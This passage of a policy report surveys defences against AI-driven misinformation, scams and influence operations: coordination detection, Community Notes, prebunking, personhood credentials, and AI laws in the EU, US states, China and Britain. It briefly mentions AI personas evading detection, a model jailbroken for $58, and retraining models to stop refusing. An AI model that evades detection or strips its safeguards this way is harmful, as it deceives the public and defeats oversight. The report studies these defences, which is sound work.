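Platforms can look for fake accounts by their behaviour rather than what they post. Software searches for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, such as the fifteen that shared the Talarico video at once. Fifteen strangers sharing a video at random times of day would almost never all do so in the same minute. But real people also react together, as when thousands of fans post within seconds of a goal, so the software has to compare suspicious accounts with what ordinary users were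 doing at the time.

Schroeder and colleagues favour this approach partly because the platform doesn't have to decide what is true. It can also catch deception that a fact-checker would miss. The Chinese operators, for example, posed as Americans who were worried about data centres. They linked to genuine news stories, and only their identities were false.

The method has two serious weaknesses. AI personas can avoid looking alike, and the method can flag genuine grassroots campaigns, which are also coordinated. Platforms also have a reason not to search hard, since fake accounts raise the activity figures on which advertising revenue depends. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want governments to require continuous monitoring with outside audits, although they warn that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes. They do not test this approach, but a trial with planted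 AI personas would show how many a platform can find.

### Notes written by users

X, Meta and other platforms now let users correct one another. On X, volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate each other's proposals, in a system called Community Notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, its software fits this equation to the ratings:

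*rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)*

Suppose 90 raters lean left and 10 lean right. Note A satisfies 90 per cent of the left-leaning raters and 10 per cent of the right-leaning ones, while note B satisfies 80 per cent and 70 per cent respectively. A simple vote would favour A by 82 to 79. But if the average rating is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and the two viewpoints are coded as 1 and −1, A scores only 0.1 for helpfulness and B 0.35. The equation attributes most of A's support to its slant, so B is much more likely to appear.

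Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 46.1 per cent once a note appeared, but by only 11.6 per cent over the post's whole life, because about three quarters of the reposts had already happened. Most proposed notes never appeared at all. Only 16.9 per cent of the posts displayed one, so if those posts were as popular as the rest, notes reduced reposts across the whole group by only:

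*0.169 × 11.6 = 2.0 per cent*

Estimates of the effect also conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a study that found a 61 per cent reduction in the spread of misleading posts and a later study by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement.

Language models have made Community Notes on X faster and more plentiful. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that AI writers helped to raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 per cent in about a year. X's own AI wrote 52 per cent of the notes displayed in June 2026, though people still decide which notes appear. The researchers work for X, but they have published the software.

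More proposed notes don't help if the raters can't agree. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. A news agency's automated feed had updated some candidates a minute before others, and Pratt had gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, but X displayed none of them. Requiring agreement across political lines stops one side from controlling the notes, but it also lets either side block a correction it dislikes.

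The same problem probably affected the midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it identified on X carried no note. Election claims are particularly hard for notes, which do better on subjects such as scams and miracle cures, where neither party has a reason to defend the falsehood.

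In 2025, Meta replaced its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, which users write. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. One improvement is that users can flag politicians' posts, which Meta had not let its fact-checkers do. But notes depend on the professional fact-checkers they are replacing. Miller and colleagues cite research which found that notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. If platforms stop paying for fact-checking, volunteers will have less to cite.

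### Warnings, corrections and early answers

Advance warnings, or "prebunking", teach people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. When they ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. The gain is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. The YouTube test measured recognition within a day, so it doesn't establish that viewers later believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

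Chatbots can have a larger effect on people who already hold a false belief. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each believed, answering their particular reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Reaching such people is difficult, as it is for political campaigns, because the researchers paid participants to talk and a committed believer has little reason to start such a conversation. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that clearly labelled AI agents could approach communities where manipulation has been detected, but they recognise that a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent.

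Election offices can prevent some falsehoods by publishing clear answers in advance, which also fills the data voids that mislead chatbots. In the case of the Pratt rumour, Grok at first called the result anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete, and its answers became accurate once corrections were online. A notice before election night that candidates' totals might update a minute apart would have made the explanation available to Grok and the public from the start. The benefit is limited, though, because many people went on believing the rumour after a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration had checked the records and called it false.

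Officials also have to get their answers noticed. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes short-handed election offices that struggle to draw attention to corrections. An early answer is most likely to help voters looking for a deadline or an address, and least likely to help those who think the office is corrupt.

### Limiting floods without shutting people out

Institutions that receive too much text can make it harder to submit, but each method keeps out some people who have good reasons to write:

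| Measure | What it limits best | Cost in access | Cost in anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Bulk filing by people who expect little from each attempt | Excludes people with little money | Payment usually reveals a name |
| Identity check | Submissions in other people's names | Excludes people without documents | High, especially for whistleblowers |
| Proof of personhood | One person posing as many | Excludes people who can't obtain the proof | Low if well designed |
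| Length limit | Reading time per submission | Hurts people with complicated cases | None |

Identity checks are useful when somebody is trying to rig a consultation. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet rules were fake, and that many used real people's names without permission. An identity check would have stopped most of the fake comments, but it would not have reduced the submissions supporting the Sydney go-kart track, which apparently came from real people entitled to comment. To handle that many submissions, the council could accept short forms, group identical arguments and answer each argument once.

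Social media platforms face a harder version of the problem because many users need to stay anonymous. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The site can recognise a credential it has seen before and limit each person to one account, but two sites can't combine their records to track that person.

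This would make a network of 1,000 personas much more expensive. It would still be possible, because people could sell or rent out their credentials. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A credential also can't establish who wrote a post, since a verified person can paste in a chatbot's text.

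Small fees are simpler, but they deter some ordinary users more than companies that run many accounts. In 2023 X tested a charge of $1 a year for new accounts in New Zealand and the Philippines. At that price, the Malaysian election platform could have kept its 1,000 accounts for $1,000 a year, a minor expense for a company selling to political clients. Someone without a bank card might have had to stay off the site.

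### Sharing what each organisation sees

A developer can see the drafts of a propaganda campaign, a platform can see who read the posts, and a bank can see where a scam victim's money went, but none of them sees the whole operation. If a developer bans a network and gives a platform the names of its websites and social media accounts, the platform can look for connected accounts and send those names back. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This sharing is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest safeguards may not take part.

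The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a two-month operation in which police and banks used automation software and averted over S$38 million in potential losses. That is about S$63,000 per attempt, although some victims might have stopped in time anyway. Sharing warnings between banks can also spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly flags a customer and four others act on the warning, an innocent person may be unable to pay rent.

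The US government has withdrawn from much of this work. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned social media companies about foreign operations. The federal cybersecurity agency also cut its election-security work and stopped funding a centre through which local election offices shared reports of attacks. Critics of these programmes had argued that official warnings pressured platforms to remove lawful speech.

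The effect of the cuts is hard to measure because unreported operations can't be counted. Private researchers have filled part of the gap, and Graphika linked the Talarico video to a Russian group within a day. But these researchers have no access to secret intelligence and can't compel a company to hand over records. Schroeder and colleagues propose an international network of universities, charities and public institutions that would publish verified reports of AI influence operations. The network could give regulators independent evidence, though it would still depend on platforms for data.

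### Can resilience replace safeguards?

Rescorla comes close to the view that if determined abusers can always find a model that will help them, governments should stop worrying about models and concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Bernardi and colleagues consider adaptation a complement to safeguards, as do Bengio and colleagues, who describe current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

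The answer depends on the harm. Roughly:

*lasting harm = attempts × share that succeed × damage from each × share nobody can repair*

Banks can reduce the last three factors for scams. Safeguards on models do little to reduce the first because scammers can easily switch models, so most of the protection can come from resilience. However, a refund doesn't undo all the harm. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, 85 per cent of victims reported long-term effects such as distress or loss of trust.

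The effects of a false story are hard to undo. A correction may reach only some of the people who believed it, and it comes too late for anyone who has already voted. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections. Those reruns were mostly prompted by problems with how officials had run the vote or counted it, which investigators can establish from records. Proving that a false story changed enough votes to alter a result would be far more difficult, and cancelling elections too readily would damage trust in them.

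Cyberattacks can cause both reversible and irreversible damage. A hospital with good backups can restore its computers within days, but it can't make stolen medical records private again or bring back a patient who died because an operation was cancelled.

Almost nothing can repair the worst damage from a biological attack. Societies can make an attack harder, for instance if companies that sell synthetic DNA check customers' orders, and they can limit its spread with early detection, protective equipment and vaccines. But those defences take time. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. By then, about 1.5 million people had died. Safeguards that prevent even a few attempts are therefore much more valuable against biological attacks than against fraud,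 and they are most valuable while vaccines and other defences are still too slow.

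## What does the law require, and what has it changed?

The British refund rule changed how banks behaved partly because they had to pay when a customer was deceived. Laws on language models are rarely so direct. Most require companies to assess risks, publish documents or label content, and most took effect only in 2025 or 2026. Their requirements are fairly clear, but there is little evidence so far of what they have achieved.

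### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. Under the Act, this risk depends on a model's capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. The threshold is a rough guide to danger, because a developer that trains efficiently may build a very capable model while staying below it.

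Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models classified as posing systemic risk, including open-weight ones. Developers have to test these models, including by red teaming, and assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies. Signatories decide how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. Although no regulator was going to read it, the reply firm's threat model followed much the same steps.

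Every signatory to the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four, along with threats to fundamental rights.

The Code's list of systemic risks does not include misinformation. The closest item is harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. A model unusually good at covert political persuasion could qualify, but a chatbot that gave thousands of voters an outdated deadline would not, because nobody would be trying to distort anything. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer could choose to include false answers, but the Code does not require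 it to. This is a notable gap, since the 272 surveyed experts put false information among the five most severe risks.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

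So far the AI Office seems mainly to have asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet used those powers.

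Another complaint in the letter is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations takes skilled staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can check a few important claims but probably not every test result from every large developer.

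In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The amendment left Articles 51 and 55 unchanged but gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most products that developers build on their own models, and AI within the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other products. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about this supervision, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

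### California and New York

Two American states, California and New York, have laws on the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53, partly because New York's governor had it rewritten to follow the California law. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version relies on disclosure instead.

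| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 training calculations, or designated | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
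| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes most of the harms that language models are known to cause. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related fraud in 2025, but across more than 22,000 separate incidents. False answers about voting would not count either, however many people received them.

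The fines are also small for companies of this size. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the published framework as evidence, might deter these developers more.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike following different rules in different states have asked for a single federal standard, but Congress has not passed one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main attempts to override state laws over the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

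President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws on AI in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement saying that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this.

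Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker version before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits may have influenced that decision, though the governor had had doubts about the law since signing it in 2024.

Congress has considered several ways of overriding state laws:

- Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it combined the three-year limit on state laws with federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers.
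- The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would vary developers' duties with their size and require independent audits. It would stop states from adding duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
- In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

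The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). In this respect it would be stricter than SB 53. But two of the bill's three areas, risk transparency and incident reporting, are also the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it could displace much of both. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law.

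Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a federal law that sets minimum requirements more likely than one that limits what states can require. SB 53 remains in force until Congress passes a law or a court rules.

### Labels in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU AI Act deals with deception more directly. A chatbot has to make clear that it is not a person. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

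These duties began on 2 August 2026, though according to Lewis Silkin (2026), systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. More than 180 organisations have signed a code on how to comply, including OpenAI, which already marks images and audio. 高 reports that in August OpenAI described marking text as a future step, for when standards had matured. Article 50 requires marks only as far as they are technically feasible, and watermarks are unreliable in short or edited text, so companies may argue about how much they have to do.

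China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, 11 months before the EU's. They require a visible label where the content could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data that identifies the company that produced the content. A company can leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

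The largest difference is that China also requires platforms to check for labels. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user has declared the content to be AI-made, it must mark the content as possibly generated. If it only detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected. The rules also ban maliciously removing or forging labels.

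China's approach could catch more unlabelled material, including the output of open-weight models, but it relies on detection software that can wrongly flag honest writers' work as AI-generated. Hidden labels and stored records could also help the police trace both scammers and dissidents. In Europe, Article 50 does not require platforms to search for marks, but a separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce their risks.

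### Does the Digital Services Act reach chatbots?

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The law's idea of systemic risk is much broader than the AI Act's. It includes illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and mental health, however advanced the technology is. An outdated voting deadline therefore fits this law's idea of systemic risk much better than the one in the AI Act's Code.

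The Digital Services Act already covered some AI answers, such as those from Grok on X and AI Overviews in Google Search, because they appeared within a larger service. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission extended the Act's strictest rules to ChatGPT by classing it as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

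It is less clear whether the DSA covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users there. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. If it did not, OpenAI would have to examine the risk of ChatGPT finding a bad web page, but perhaps not the risk of it inventing an answer, which may do as much harm.

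The designation also gives researchers a right to request data on systemic risks. Approved researchers could ask OpenAI for a random sample of real users' questions, although privacy rules would limit what they received. The tests of election answers lacked such a sample. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

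Enforcement can be slow. The Commission imposed its first fine under this law in December 2025, after a two-year investigation, whereas Grok made its millions of sexualised images in 11 days. The Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers.

### Action over the Grok images

Authorities moved faster over those images. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. X tightened its restrictions in mid-January. The threat of legal action is a plausible reason for the change, though public anger and the risk of losing advertisers may also have contributed.

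The images also led the EU to ban, in its July amendments, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

A company can break this ban without intending anyone to make such images, if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. In effect, EU law now requires companies to anticipate this kind of misuse. A company that never tested how its system responds to obvious requests for such images would find it hard to defend itself. Under the amendments, companies are also expected to correct misuse that people report after release.

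The ban covers pictures that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that show neither. Many pictures made by asking Grok to "put her in a bikini" would probably remain legal under the ban, even though the estimate of 3 million images included them.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The United States has no general AI law, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those involving AI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation does not establish that either company broke the law.

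This kind of enforcement can make a voluntary promise binding. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger and then doesn't, the FTC may be able to treat the statement as deceptive even though no law required the test. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

The FTC's view of misuse can also change with its leadership. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, a small company, to stop offering a tool that could write detailed fake reviews from very little information. Under new leadership, it cancelled the order in December 2025, arguing that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Fake reviews remained illegal throughout, but the ten-person firm with the reply agent would have received opposite advice from its lawyers within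 15 months.

### Britain waits for an international agreement

Britain has no dedicated AI law. In a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will promote the compact as G20 president in 2027. *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a domestic bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

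Waiting for shared international rules has some advantages, because the largest developers are mostly American or Chinese and would have less reason to avoid strict countries. But principles agreed by 20 governments are likely to be vague, and the G20 can't fine a company. Britain's experience with banks and Grok suggests that a national rule can be useful before other countries agree. In early 2026, Britain brought into force a criminal offence, already passed by Parliament, of creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

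### Free speech and election deepfakes

The US Constitution limits what governments can do about political falsehoods. California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024, after a parody video imitated Kamala Harris's voice. One prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Federal judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025.

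Mendez found that the first law violated the right to free speech. The law restricted speech based on its content, and the state could have used milder measures, such as publishing corrections. It allowed labelled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen on the Harris video. The second law failed because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

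Supporters of such laws can reply that corrections often come too late, as they did for many people who saw the Talarico video. That is a serious problem, but a ban on distribution would not have solved it. Researchers linked the video to a Russian group that American courts can't easily reach, so the ban would have been enforced mainly against Americans who shared it, some of whom presumably believed it.

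Narrower laws have better prospects. States can more easily punish lies about when or where to vote than lies about a candidate, because the harm is specific and the truth is easy to establish. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

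### Small firms, open weights and careless companies

Small companies often complain that only large ones can afford to comply. This is a weak objection to the rules on systemic risk, which apply to only a handful of developers. It is a stronger objection to the labelling rules, because the EU AI Act treats a company that sells an AI product under its own name as the product's "provider", even if another company trained the model. If the reply firm had customers in the EU, it would have to make sure that people knew they were talking to software and that its agent's posts were marked as AI-generated.

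The Act does limit the fines. A small company pays at most the lower of the two maximums, and the July amendments extended this protection to somewhat larger firms. With 10,000 customers paying $20 a month, the reply firm would earn $2.4 million a year:

*0.03 × $2.4 million = $72,000*

That would hurt a firm with ten employees, but €15 million would bankrupt it. Legal advice may be the greater burden, because the firm has to pay for it even if it never breaks a rule.

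Open-weight models are harder to regulate. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The new ban on sexual images applies only if someone can produce them without "significant technical modification" of the system. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests might count as significant, although uncensored versions of popular models are easy to find. If so, the original developer could escape responsibility for a foreseeable misuse. Regulators can still act against a company that turns such a model into a commercial app, but this would affect only people who pay for a simple tool, not those who build their own.

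The rules may also mostly bind companies that were already careful. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's whole Code of Practice in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. However, Article 55 binds all five companies whether or not they signed. The more serious weakness is that neither Article 55 nor SB 53 sets a minimum standard for safeguards. A company could assess its risks, publish a framework and still release a model that somebody can jailbreak for $58. The ban on sexual images is stricter because it requires safeguards that reliably prevent a particular result.

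### Have the laws changed what companies do?

The clearest changes so far are in what companies publish and label. Anthropic released a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, though it largely described what the company was already doing. In China, large platforms including WeChat, Douyin and Weibo introduced labelling features when the rules took effect. But most AI content may still be unlabelled, and the features may not have reduced the number of people deceived.

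SB 53 has also given outsiders a legal basis for accusing companies of breaking their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about a broken promise, but the state's attorney general could now take it to court. Companies may respond by writing their frameworks more carefully or more vaguely.

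The EU's Code may have influenced what developers test. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code named that risk, but the company may have planned the change anyway.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these AI laws has reduced fraud, influence operations or false answers. The British refund rule, which does not mention AI, is still the best example of a law with a measured effect on a harm that language models can worsen.

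ChatGPT's designation makes it possible to test whether the law improves chatbots' answers. France elects a president in April 2027, three months after OpenAI's new duties begin. Researchers could ask ChatGPT and several chatbots without those duties a fixed set of questions about French voting rules in December 2026, and repeat them just before the election. If ChatGPT's answers improved much more than the others', the law would be a plausible cause, although an ordinary model update could have the same effect.
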